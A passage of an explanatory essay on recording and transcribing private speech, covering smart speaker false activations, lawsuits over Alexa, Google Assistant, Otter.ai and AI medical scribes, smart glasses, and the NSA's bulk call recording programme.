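An employer may not use software that judges from workers' voices whether they are angry. According to the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban doesn't apply if the employer transcribes the same words and uses a language model to judge the workers' mood from the text, because text isn't biometric data. This distinction made more sense when software could infer little about mood from words alone. Data protection law may still prohibit the practice, but an employee would have to argue that it was unnecessary or excessive instead of pointing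 to a clear ban.

### Germany's stricter rules on private speech

Section 201 of the German Criminal Code also makes it an offence to record someone's "non-publicly spoken" words without authority. The maximum penalty is three years in prison, or five for public officials. The offence applies to participants in the conversation too, so the friend who secretly records the remark at the bus stop could be committing a crime in Germany, as in California.

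The offence doesn't cover everything people say in the street. German courts have disagreed about whether it covers words that passers-by could easily hear, particularly when people recorded police officers on duty. A device that transcribes speech without saving the sound may also fall outside the wording, because this part of the section refers to recording on a sound medium. The section separately prohibits using a device to listen in on private words, which might cover such transcription.

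German police may bug a suspect's home with judicial approval, but the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on 3 March 2004 that human dignity protects a core of private life that the state may not monitor for any purpose. Talk about crimes that someone has committed doesn't belong to this core. If a couple in a bugged flat begins to talk about something intimate, officers must stop listening and recording, and must delete anything they have already captured from that part of the conversation.

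The court added that police may have to forgo purely automatic recording so that someone can stop it in time. The need for a human listener would itself be a protection, because police could not leave thousands of microphones running unattended. Software might eventually recognise intimate talk and stop recording more reliably than a tired officer could, but it would have to analyse the conversation to know when to stop.

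## Smart speakers

American and German courts protect conversation most strongly in the home, but millions of people have put an internet-connected microphone there themselves. A smart speaker is a loudspeaker with microphones that answers spoken requests, usually through a voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant or Apple's Siri. It often stands a few metres from the people talking, so it's much better placed than a gunshot sensor to record them. Software is the main thing that stops it from sending everything it picks up.

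### What leaves the home

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) took control of a first-generation Amazon Echo and decrypted its traffic with Amazon's servers. Their paper, *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, gives the clearest public account of how a smart speaker works.

1. The microphones run all the time, and the speaker briefly holds the latest sound in a buffer.
2. A small model on the device scores the sound from 0 to 1 for how much it resembles the wake word. The model for one wake word, "Computer", took up less than two megabytes.
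3. If the score is between 0.1 and 0.57, the speaker logs a near miss and sends no audio.
4. If the score is above 0.57, the light comes on and the speaker starts to upload sound, beginning about half a second before the wake word. The threshold drops to 0.43 when the speaker is playing music or is in a call.
5. A larger model on Amazon's servers looks for the wake word again. If it doesn't find it, it tells the speaker to stop, but by then the speaker has sent at least one or two seconds of sound.
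6. If the server agrees, Amazon transcribes the request and answers it. It also stores the recording, unless the customer has opted out. These uploads can last ten seconds or more.

The recording includes anyone else talking at the time. Google, Apple and Microsoft also used a second check on their servers. Ten of the 11 speakers in the study had their light on whenever audio left the device. The other, a Xiaomi speaker, seemed to upload near misses with its light off.

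A few Echo models used to offer a setting that turned requests into text on the device and sent Amazon only the text. Amazon removed the setting on 28 March 2025, saying that its new generative AI features relied on its servers and that fewer than 0.03 percent of customers had used it. Customers can still tell Amazon not to save their recordings, but the device must still send the audio to Amazon.

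### How often speakers wake by mistake

In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of television drama and comedy to seven smart speakers, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. They used a camera to detect when the speakers lit up, and checked the subtitles to see whether anyone had said the wake word.

The most widely repeated result is up to 19 false activations a day, which appears in TechRadar's *Your smart speaker could be listening in on your conversations by accident*. It came from preliminary findings that Dubois and colleagues have since replaced. Their final headline figure is 0.95 an hour, but that is for one Echo model during one programme, *Riverdale*. Over all the programmes, the speaker with the most false activations was one that used Microsoft's assistant Cortana. It had 54 different false activations in the American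 tests, or at most 0.4 an hour. Someone who had the television on for five hours a day might get one or two a day from it.

The median false activation lasted four seconds or less on every device, though one in ten on the Apple speaker lasted at least ten seconds. Four seconds of speech at a normal rate is about ten words, enough for the whole remark in the café about seeing a lawyer.

Schönherr and colleagues used a wider range of recordings. They played news, television and read-aloud speech from a loudspeaker a metre away, and 24 hours of the dinner-party recordings that CHiME-6 later used. The table shows how often speakers listening for each English wake word activated by mistake.

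| Wake word | All 13 days of recordings | Dinner parties only (24 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 | 1 |
| Alexa | 100 | 1 |
| Computer | 80 | 3 |
| Amazon | 67 | 10 |
| Echo | 43 | 0 |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 23 | 7 |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 1 |

The dinner parties, the closest thing in either study to real conversation at home, set off most of the speakers less often than scripted speech did, partly because the guests said fewer words per hour. Typical mistakes were "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". *LeakyPick* (2020) found 89 words that reliably woke an Echo Dot set to "Alexa". But many false activations are unpredictable. Most of those in the study by Dubois and colleagues occurred in fewer than a quarter of the repeat tests.

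Evidence from a lawsuit against Amazon gives a much lower rate in ordinary use. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) puts it at one to three false wakes per device per month. According to the order, a device decides whether to wake about 2.4 million times a month, or roughly once a second, and wakes by mistake in about one in a million of those decisions. Amazon called false wakes "exceedingly rare" internally, but declined to tell the public they were "very rare" because most people would eventually experience one.

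In the laboratory, the wake word "Alexa" produced about one false activation for every three hours of sound. At that rate, three to nine hours of nearby television would be enough to reach Amazon's monthly average, and many households play that much in a couple of days. Amazon's average may be lower because the laboratory speakers stood very close to constant speech, while many real ones sit in quiet rooms, or because Amazon has improved its software since 2020. Amazon's servers also rejected about half of the laboratory activations, and it isn't clear whether Amazon's average includes rejected activations.

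This amounts to perhaps a couple of minutes of recording a year for any one household, but the total is large because there are so many speakers. The plaintiffs' evidence suggested hundreds of millions of false wakes since Alexa's launch in 2014. If there were 300 million and each lasted four seconds, they would add up to about 330,000 hours of sound from people's homes. The true figure may be much higher, because Amazon had sold more than 100 million Alexa devices by 2019, and even one false wake a month on each would produce 100 million a month.

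### What companies did with the recordings

In 2019 journalists revealed that people working for Amazon, Google and Apple listened to some customers' recordings to improve the software. The Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings and found 153 in which nobody had given the wake phrase. *Google will settle its Assistant spying lawsuit for $68 million* (Bonifield, 2026) reports that reviewers recalled hearing private conversations. After an uproar, many companies paused the reviews.

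About 15 percent of VRT's recordings were therefore accidental, compared with about 1 percent in the Amazon case. The leaked recordings weren't a random sample, and a company might well send reviewers the clips that were hardest for its software to process. If so, accidental recordings are more likely than ordinary commands to reach a human listener.

In 2023 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely. They also alleged that when parents asked Amazon to delete recordings, it did not delete all the transcripts, which left a record of what the children had said. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and to delete some of the data.

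The table shows the main American cases.

| Case | Amount | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, children's recordings | $25 million | Settled in 2023 |
| Apple, accidental Siri recordings | $95 million | Settled in December 2024, payments reported in 2026 |
| Google, accidental Assistant recordings | $68 million | Judge gave final approval on 13 October 2026 |
| Amazon, accidental Alexa recordings | None yet | Three people's wiretap claims continue |
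| Amazon, Alexa voiceprints in Illinois | None yet | Mediation set for 29 October 2026 |

Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) gives the amount and date of the Apple settlement, and Captain Compliance's *Google's $68 Million Google Assistant Privacy Settlement* mentions the payments. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 1.49 million people filed claims in the Google case. People who bought a device should get about $18 to $56, and people recorded by mistake about $2 to $10. The court still had to enter a judgment before anyone got paid. Google denied wrongdoing. Its parent company, Alphabet, takes in $68 million in roughly an hour and a half, so the payment alone gives it little reason to change how its speakers work.

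The Illinois case could cost Amazon far more. It concerns Voice ID, a feature that recognises who is speaking. The certified class has 1.2 million members, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025). Illinois law sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation, so the total could in theory exceed $1 billion. The case had not settled by early October 2026, according to an updated version of Levine's *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (2025).

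### Consent from people who never signed up

The lawsuit over accidental Alexa recordings shows how poorly consent works in a shared home. Judge Robert Lasnik dismissed the plaintiffs' consumer protection claim in March 2026, partly because Amazon had disclosed that Alexa can wake by mistake. He assumed for the sake of argument that Amazon had misled people about deletion and, for a time, about how it used accidental recordings. But none of the plaintiffs had tried to delete anything, and there was no evidence that any of them had read the disclosures. In April the plaintiffs asked him to reinstate the claim, and in May Amazon opposed the request, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*.

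Three people who lived with a device registered by someone else had more success with their wiretap claims. Amazon's terms are written to cover everyone who uses the speaker, but Judge Lasnik held that using an appliance doesn't bind a person to a contract they never accepted. Under his reading of the federal Wiretap Act, Amazon may record a command to Alexa because it is a party to that conversation, but it is not a party to a remark between spouses that accidentally sets off the speaker.

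One of the three, Lorlie Tesoriero, may sue under Washington state law only over recordings made before the lawsuit. Lasnik reasoned that she knew about false wakes once she had sued over them, and that she consented to them by continuing to live with the speaker. As with the courthouse rulings, people lose protection as they learn more about the surveillance. It also seems harsh to treat staying in one's own home as consent, particularly if a partner wants to keep the device.

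Whether the recordings also broke the federal Act depends on whether Amazon made them intentionally. Lasnik left that to a jury, pointing out that Amazon sold the speakers knowing that about one recording in 100 would be a mistake. Amazon set the threshold that determines how often mistakes happen, though it didn't choose to record any particular conversation. If a jury finds these recordings intentional, makers of other devices that regularly record by accident could also be liable.

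However, each of the three has to sue alone. Lasnik had earlier refused to let people who hadn't registered a device sue as a group, because they had no way to work out how many unauthorised recordings Amazon had made of each person (MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025) summarises the decision). Matching the recordings to voiceprints might solve this, but Amazon would have to identify the voices of people who never agreed to be recorded.

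### Police requests

Police can ask a company for recordings it already holds. In the best-known case, a man was found dead in a hot tub at James Bates's house in Bentonville, Arkansas, in 2015. Police obtained a warrant for recordings from Bates's Amazon Echo. Amazon resisted on free speech grounds, then handed over the recordings in 2017 after Bates agreed. Prosecutors dropped the murder charge against Bates later that year.

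It's hard to tell how common such requests are, because Amazon's published totals for government demands don't separate Alexa audio from its other consumer data. The requests are also unlikely to produce a recording of the crime itself. A speaker that wakes falsely three times a month has about a 1 in 240 chance of doing so in any given hour, although a loud argument might make a false wake more likely. Ordinary commands are probably more useful to investigators, because they show when someone was at home and awake.

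### Whether phones listen to target advertisements

Many people believe that their phones secretly listen to them, usually because they saw an advertisement for something they had just talked about. *Panoptispy* (Pan, Ren and colleagues, 2018), the largest test of this, examined 17,260 Android apps. TechTarget reported at the time that the study found no evidence of apps secretly switching on microphones and sending out the audio. It did find that some apps sent recordings of the phone's screen to other companies.

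That is good evidence about apps in 2018, but phones can now transcribe speech much more easily than they could then. A phone that uploaded compressed speech all day would send roughly 170 megabytes, which researchers could notice. An app that transcribed speech on the phone could send only the text, which would be small enough to hide in normal traffic. Transcription would still use battery power, and current phones show an indicator when an app uses the microphone, so a popular app would have trouble keeping this secret for long.

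The belief gained support in 2024, when the press obtained sales material from Cox Media Group, an American media company. Willison (2026) summarises its claim that smart devices capture "real-time intent data by listening to our conversations". Cox sold small businesses a service based on this claim, called "Active Listening". In May 2026 the FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that Cox and two smaller firms had been reselling email lists at a large markup. The three firms agreed to pay $930,000, and the FTC finalised 20-year orders against them in August, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*.

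Willison theorizes that "active listening" began as a fancy name for ordinary ad targeting, and that sales staff then took the metaphor too far. This seems plausible. The case shows that one company lied when it claimed to listen to conversations, but it doesn't rule out that another company does.

The FTC also said that the service would have been illegal if it had worked, because accepting an app's mandatory terms is not opt-in consent to the use of voice data from inside someone's home. The companies settled, so no court ruled on this view. It fits poorly with the Alexa case, where people who registered a device lost their wiretap claims after accepting Amazon's terms. The difference may be that people who buy a smart speaker expect it to record something, which few would expect of a weather app.

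Speech does influence advertisements in a less secret way. A separate lawsuit accused Amazon of using what people said to Alexa for advertising, and the court dismissed it because Amazon's policies allowed the practice. The plaintiffs in the Google case alleged that even accidental recordings led to targeted advertisements, but the settlement did not establish whether this was true.

The Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined used a list of audio fingerprints to help it ignore television commercials that contained its wake word. It reported matches to Amazon, and the researchers warned that the company could use these reports to work out what a household watches. A company can therefore learn something commercially useful from the sound in a room without recording any conversation.

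### What an update or a court order could change

The main protection on the Echo was a threshold of 0.57, which Amazon could lower on every speaker with an update. Amazon could also make its speakers upload near misses, as the Xiaomi speaker seemed to do. Such changes can also happen by accident. Dubois and colleagues mention a bug that made Google's Home Mini send audio to Google continuously.

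A court might also order a company to turn a suspect's speaker into a bug. In 2003 a federal appeals court considered a similar order involving a car's built-in emergency phone system. It ruled against the FBI, but mainly because the eavesdropping stopped the emergency service from working. A smart speaker could presumably record a room and still answer questions, so this reasoning might not protect its owner.

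Outsiders can notice a change from the speaker's light, the list of recordings that some companies show their customers, and the amount of data the speaker sends. Dubois and colleagues compared all three. For the Amazon and Google speakers, the light and the company's list agreed on at least 96 percent of false activations. Four activations were missing from the lists, but network traffic suggested that the speaker had sent audio for three of them.

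Monitoring network traffic is the most independent way to check whether a speaker is sending recordings because it doesn't rely on the company's honesty, but it works better on some devices than others. An idle Google speaker never sent more than 42 kilobytes in a second, and an activated one always reached at least 50, so the researchers could tell them apart. Apple's speaker sometimes sent 146 kilobytes in a second while idle, which was enough to hide a recording. *LeakyPick* describes a detector a household could use, which plays sounds in a room and looks for a response in the traffic.

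These methods would probably catch an update that made millions of speakers upload audio all day, because only one researcher would need to notice. They would be much less likely to catch a speaker that transcribed speech itself and sent the text, or a court order that affected a single suspect's device. Under such an order, the researchers' own speakers would behave normally, and only someone monitoring the suspect's network might see the difference.

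## Meeting note-takers, wearable recorders and smart glasses

Unlike smart speakers, which should ignore most of what people say near them, meeting note-takers, medical scribes and wearable recorders are designed to capture conversation. They store speech as text that the owner can search, so nobody has to repurpose them for capture.

Their microphones are also well placed. A pendant hangs about 30 centimetres from the wearer's mouth and perhaps a metre from a companion's. By the open-air formula given earlier, the companion's voice is about 10 decibels quieter at the pendant than the wearer's, and a voice two metres away is another 6 decibels quieter. In a noisy café, a pendant should therefore pick up the companion fairly well and the next table badly, especially because it has too few microphones for the separation methods that worked best on the CHiME dinner-party recordings. Online meetings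 are much easier because each person usually has their own microphone and the meeting program lists the participants' names, which makes it far simpler to work out who said what.

### What the devices record and keep

Otter.ai, a California company founded in 2016, had over 25 million users by March 2025 and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue, according to *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), the complaint that began the main lawsuit over note-takers. The complaint, which relies heavily on Otter's own help pages, says that Otter's software joins Zoom, Google Meet and Microsoft Teams calls as a participant and sends the sound to the company as people talk. If the host has no Otter account, the software asks the host for permission to join, but it asks nobody else. If the host has linked an Otter account to the meeting program, it might not ask anyone. Otter can email participants a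 notice beforehand, but that setting is off by default. A rival, Read.ai, lets anyone in the meeting stop the recording.

Otter can also spread through an organisation without its managers deciding to adopt it. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes how one employee can give Otter access to a work calendar by signing up. Otter then joins every meeting on the calendar, including ones the employee declined, and emails notes to the other attendees, which prompts some of them to sign up too. Revoking Otter's access doesn't delete what it has already collected.

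Granola, a newer product, takes sound directly from the user's microphone and computer speakers, so no extra participant appears in the meeting. Its website has advertised that "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Users can notify others with a chat message or a video watermark, but both are off by default. Granola says it doesn't save the audio, but it produces a transcript.

AI medical scribes record a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Abridge, one of the largest suppliers, expected in June 2025 to handle more than 50 million medical conversations that year. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, announced in 2024 that it was introducing Abridge. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that the software records entire appointments, including therapy sessions. Clinicians must get the patient's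 consent, but several said that Kaiser hadn't told them where it stored the recordings, for how long, or who could use them.

Recording pendants and wristbands are a smaller market. Plaud, which makes credit-card-sized recorders and others that clip to clothing, had sold more than a million by 2025. The Bee wristband, which cost about $50 in 2025, listened throughout the day unless the wearer muted it. Its maker said it kept transcripts and discarded the audio. Friend, a pendant that its maker advertised all over the New York subway in 2025, had sold only a few thousand.

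Smart glasses sell much better. EssilorLuxottica, which makes them with Meta, said it sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, compared with about two million in the previous two years combined. The glasses record video when the wearer presses a button or asks for it, and a wake word starts the voice assistant. In April 2025 Meta began storing recordings of these voice requests for up to a year. Wearers could delete the recordings but could no longer opt out.

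| Product | Records by default | Processed | Kept | What other people see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otter | The whole meeting | Otter's servers | Audio and text, with no fixed limit | An extra participant |
| Granola | The whole meeting | Remote servers | Text | Nothing |
| Abridge | The whole appointment, once a clinician starts it | Outside servers | Notes, and audio for a period that therapists say they don't know | Nothing, unless the clinician asks for consent |
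| Bee (2025) | All nearby talk, unless muted | Remote servers | Text | A wristband |
| Meta's glasses | Video with sound, or a voice request, when the wearer starts it | The glasses and phone, or Meta's servers for requests | Voice requests for up to a year | A small light during video |

Two lawsuits dispute how Meta's glasses work in practice. In one, a wearer alleges that the glasses recorded several conversations without anyone saying the trigger words, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*. Smart speakers have faced similar claims, but the microphone in the glasses moves with its owner. The other suit alleges that Meta secretly stored private videos to train its AI. It now includes claims on behalf of bystanders, according to Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*.

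### The lawsuit against Otter

Justin Brewer joined a Zoom call on 24 February 2025 in which someone else was using Otter. Brewer had no account and says he had no reason to suspect that Otter itself would obtain and keep what he said. He sued Otter on 15 August 2025 on behalf of everyone in a similar position since August 2023, and the court later combined his case with three others. According to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026), the combined complaint also alleges that Otter took screenshots and made voiceprints to recognise people across meetings.

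Much of the case depends on whether Otter is the account holder's tool, like a tape recorder, or a separate listener, like a stranger secretly allowed to listen to the call. Otter says it merely provides a service at the direction of the host or account holder. The plaintiffs reply that Otter keeps the conversations and uses them for its own business. Otter's privacy policy supports the plaintiffs to some extent. It says the company trains its AI on "de-identified" audio and on transcripts that "may contain Personal Information", and it tells account holders to get any necessary permission from others on the call.

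Privacy policies have become useful evidence for plaintiffs more generally. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant and reached an AI agent run by SoundHound. In her lawsuit, she quotes SoundHound's policy to argue that the company used her call for its own purposes.

The Otter plaintiffs also face a problem under federal law, because one participant's consent is normally enough and the account holder gave it. So they rely on the exception for recordings made to commit a crime or civil wrong. Barnes & Thornburg point out that the federal appeals court covering California requires a wrongful purpose beyond the recording itself, which they thought could defeat a similar claim against Granola. Training commercial software on the recordings might be such a purpose, but the plaintiffs would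 still have to show that the training was itself unlawful.

Otter also argued that nobody had suffered a real injury. It said in a brief that the plaintiffs hadn't plausibly alleged that they disclosed "private or sensitive information (or any information whatsoever)", according to MLex's *Otter.ai files reply in support of dismissing US privacy claims* (2026). *Otter.ai faces skeptical US judge in bid to dismiss privacy litigation* (Miller, 2026) reports that Judge Eumi Lee told the company at a hearing on 3 August 2026 that she was "not persuaded". Ten days later she let the main claims continue.

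| Claim | What Otter allegedly did | Ruling of 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Wiretap Act | Intercepted calls for a wrongful purpose | Continues |
| California wiretap law | Listened as a third party without everyone's consent | Core claim continues |
| Illinois biometric law | Made voiceprints without permission | Continues |
| Computer-access laws | Accessed participants' computers without permission | Dismissed |
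| Invasion of privacy | Intruded on private conversations | Continues for one plaintiff |

The first four outcomes appear in MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). The last comes from *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, a column by the consultant O'Connell, which says that the surviving plaintiff described a call with a medical provider, while others had only called their conversations "sensitive". *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (Mealey's, 2026) likewise reports that several plaintiffs failed to show a reasonable expectation of privacy. The judge allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint.

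This ruling decided only whether the allegations against Otter, if true, would break the law. Otter can still dispute the facts, and the court has not yet allowed anyone to sue on behalf of a class. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) overstates the ruling when it tells clients that the court found Otter had acted as an eavesdropper. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) describes the decision more accurately.

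The outcome could also differ elsewhere. In January 2026, an Illinois federal court dismissed a wiretap claim, brought only under federal law, against the phone company RingCentral and its customer Heartland Dental (Holland & Knight, 2026). In a case about Invoca, another call-analysis company, a court took a broader approach, in which it is enough that a supplier is capable of using the conversations for its own purposes. That approach would cover most cloud transcription services, whatever their contracts promise.

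A plaintiff who sues over the capture of a private conversation may have to describe that conversation in a public court document. According to Clifford Chance, Judge Lee required factual detail about what people had discussed before she would treat a conversation as confidential. This is in tension with *Flanagan*, in which California's highest court held that the subject of a conversation doesn't matter to whether it is confidential. In July 2026, a judge in the same district dismissed a suit over Google's Gemini, partly because the plaintiffs could not identify any personal information that Gemini had accessed in their email, chats or meetings. Ordinary users would struggle to find out what a company's software has read. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint.

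California law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so 20,000 successful claims would cost Otter about as much as its annual revenue in early 2025. That gives Otter a stronger reason to change its defaults than Google had after its $68 million settlement.

### Medical scribes and voiceprints in court

Patients have sued several health systems that use Abridge. One patient accuses Sharp HealthCare in San Diego of secretly recording patients and falsely noting that they had consented (KPBS, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, 2025). He learned of the recording by reading his medical notes (Becker's Hospital Review, *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*). TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use* covers a similar suit from April 2026 against two other California health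 systems. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports another under Pennsylvania's wiretap law.

*Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*, from eMarketer, points out that Abridge's website gives clinicians a script for asking permission, so a central question is whether they used it. In the lawsuit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, a parent also alleges that Abridge used recordings of children's appointments to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes the claims, according to Van Alstin's *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*. If the allegation is true, asking permission to record would not have been enough, because the patient also needed to know what Abridge would do with the recording.

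Patients may also have no right to hear these recordings. A Washington state judge treated exam-room audio as administrative material, similar to a doctor's handwritten notes, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. Without access to the audio, patients may find it harder to get an error corrected, such as a missing "no" in "no chest pain".

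Other suits concern voiceprints, which companies in Illinois may collect only after giving notice and getting written permission. Law360's *Pierson Walker et al v. Otter.ai, Inc* (2025) lists an early case against Otter, and Fireflies, another note-taker, faces similar claims. In September 2026 a suit accused Zoom of taking voiceprints through its AI assistant (Richards, 2026, *Zoom collected Illinois users' voiceprints without consent*). These cases could affect nearly every product that labels speakers by voice, since diarization relies on similar data. A company could argue that data it deletes after the meeting is not a voiceprint, but that argument is much weaker if it uses the data to recognise the same person in later meetings.

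### The French regulator's view of smart glasses

Social Europe's *AI Note-Takers at Work* (2026) argues that consent is probably invalid under the GDPR when one participant collects it for everyone, and that employees often can't freely refuse their employer anyway. A company can restrict which software its staff use in meetings, but it's much harder to control the recording devices strangers wear in the street.

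The CNIL addressed that problem in a statement on 29 June 2026. In January it had surveyed a representative sample of 2,128 French adults online, and 67 percent thought smart glasses posed a risk to privacy. Respondents worried about consent, deepfakes and what would happen to the data. The survey is good evidence that the glasses make people uneasy, but it doesn't measure how often wearers record anyone.

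The CNIL considers indicator lights insufficient, because people can see them only from nearby and some uses don't switch on a light. Lights are even less useful as a warning about sound, because the microphone may pick up the voice of someone sitting behind the wearer, who can't see a light on the front of the glasses. The CNIL also warned that people who can never be sure whether they are being recorded may begin to censor themselves.

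The CNIL's modest action plan is to study the legal and technical questions with other European data protection authorities, consult other French regulators and discuss the subject at public events. Meanwhile, it advises wearers to tell people nearby when they are using the glasses, switch off functions they don't need, and turn the glasses off wherever they would have to turn off a phone. This advice works only if wearers choose to follow it, and the statement sets no new requirements for manufacturers.

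### Evidence for the benefits

The best evidence concerns doctors' time. Kaiser's medical group in northern California estimated that scribes saved its doctors about 15,800 hours of documentation over roughly 2.6 million appointments, an average of only about 22 seconds each, although some doctors benefited much more than others. In a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, researchers randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to neither. One scribe reduced note-writing time by roughly 10 percent relative to the doctors without one, and the other made no clear difference.

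A nurse practitioner at Dayton Children's said the software also helped with accuracy and work-life balance. But Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser social worker and union steward, told The Markup that managers recommend Abridge to staff who fall behind on their notes, and that some use it because they fear for their jobs. Those therapists' patients may be agreeing to a recording that neither they nor the therapist wants.

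Unlike captions on a phone, captions in glasses let deaf people keep looking at the person who is speaking. The evidence comes mostly from small studies. A team led by Google researchers tested prototypes with 24 deaf or hard-of-hearing people and built a pair that could run for up to 15 hours. Someone reading captions or a live translation usually needs the text for only a few seconds, so a device could delete it afterwards with almost no loss to the user.

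A memory aid can't do that, since its purpose is to keep a record. In a well-known early study, a woman with severe amnesia remembered about 80 percent of recorded events after repeatedly reviewing pictures from a camera she wore, compared with about half when she used a written diary. The study had only one patient, and the camera recorded no sound. It is much better evidence for giving wearable recorders to people with serious memory loss than for selling them to people who sometimes forget what happened in a meeting.

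Recordings can also help the less powerful person in a conversation. Lindsay Waninger, a scientist in New Jersey, lost her job during a remote meeting in February 2025. The note-taker Fireflies kept transcribing after she left and then sent her the transcript, in which someone hoped that a candidate to replace her would be a "relatively strapping young man". She sued for sex discrimination in August 2026.

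### How private recordings could be pooled

Waninger's case also shows how easily a transcript can reach someone the speakers never expected to read it. Each owner of a note-taker holds only a small archive, but the suppliers hold many of them. Otter had processed more than a billion meetings by 2025. If the meetings averaged half an hour, they contained 500 million hours of talk, nearly 200 times as much audio as the FBI had gathered when auditors examined its backlog in 2005. At the 50 kilobytes per hour estimated earlier, the transcripts would take up about 25 terabytes, which fits on one or two large hard drives. Otter won't have kept all of them, since customers can delete their recordings. Still, its customers' archives are in a sense already pooled, although Otter's staff can't necessarily search them freely.

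The wearables market is also concentrating. Amazon agreed to buy Bee in July 2025, and Meta bought Limitless, the maker of a recording pendant, that December. Customers who chose a small start-up may therefore end up with one of the world's largest data companies as their supplier, and the people they recorded had no say in the choice of start-up or in its sale.

Companies can also pool conversations by training models on them. Granola uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models by default on its free and business plans. Barnes & Thornburg note that customers can opt out, but Granola says it can't extract data from a model it has already trained. Training is a weaker form of mass capture than keeping an archive of transcripts, because a trained model is much harder to search. But it gives a company a reason to keep conversations after the customer has finished with them.

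Courts can already order disclosure on a large scale. In the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million typed ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, which the publishers wanted as evidence about copying. The closest example for speech is the Bates murder case, in which police sought recordings from one Echo. A request for every meeting in which someone mentioned a particular person would be much broader and would raise the same doubts as the geofence warrant in *Chatrie*.

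In September 2025 the app Neon became one of the most downloaded in the United States by paying people to record their phone calls. It offered the recordings to AI companies as training data. Neon went offline within days, after journalists found a flaw that let users access other people's recordings and transcripts. The company said it recorded only its own customer's side unless both callers used the app, but one side of a call can reveal a lot about the other person.

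Larger breaches have hit companies that store written records of private conversations. In 2023 hackers stole data on about nine million patients from Perry Johnson & Associates, which transcribed doctors' dictation for American hospitals. In Finland, a hacker stole therapists' notes from the psychotherapy company Vastaamo and used them to blackmail patients in 2020. Neither company recorded whole appointments with AI. A similar breach at a scribe company could expose much more, because a doctor's dictation leaves out most of what the patient said.

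There is no well-known case of a government combining recordings from many note-takers or wearables into one searchable archive. To do so, a government would have to obtain them from several companies, in different formats and under different accounts. A single company has already done most of the work of combining its own recordings, because its transcripts include names and dates. If the allegations against Otter are true, its voiceprints also link what one person said in different meetings.

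Some organisations have started to limit recording because of the legal risk. Corporate lawyers have begun removing note-takers before meetings start, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026). This works against software that appears in the list of participants, but not against Granola or the recorders disguised as tie clips that Clifford Chance warns employers about.

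## Telephone calls recorded in bulk by intelligence agencies and prisons

A telephone's microphone is a few centimetres from the speaker's mouth, and the network carries the two voices separately. A recorded call therefore has few of the problems that make distant conversation hard to transcribe. In 2016, Microsoft researchers' software had a word error rate of 5.8 percent on a standard set of calls between strangers and 11.0 percent on calls between friends and relatives. Professional transcribers did slightly worse on both. Ten years later, the best error rate on the CHiME-6 recordings of dinner parties was 28.5 percent.

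Whoever controls a telephone network can also record calls without placing a recording device near the people talking. Intelligence agencies and prison contractors have done this for years, and their practices are the best available evidence of what operators do with speech once it is easy to capture.

### The NSA's month of stored calls

In March 2014 The Washington Post reported that a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme called MYSTIC could record every phone call in a foreign country. The report relied on people with direct knowledge of the programme and on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to Access Now's *NSA*, MYSTIC began in 2009 and reached full capacity in its first country by 2011. Common Dreams (2014) quotes the Post's description of a 30-day rolling buffer that held billions of calls.

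A tool called RETRO, short for "retrospective retrieval", let analysts play the stored calls. WRVO's *NSA Can Record, Store Phone Conversations Of Whole Countries* (2014) quotes a passage in which a manager compared it to a time machine that worked "without requiring that a person be identified in advance". An ordinary wiretap captures only what a suspect says after the investigation begins, but with RETRO the NSA already had the previous month of calls from anyone who came under suspicion.

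The Post reported that analysts listened to less than 1 percent of the calls, but each month they saved millions of excerpts for longer storage, which the 30-day limit therefore didn't cover. They could hardly have listened to much more. One billion calls of two minutes each would total about 33 million hours, and at the FBI's planning standard of 1,000 hours per linguist per year, listening to that much every month would take 400,000 linguists.

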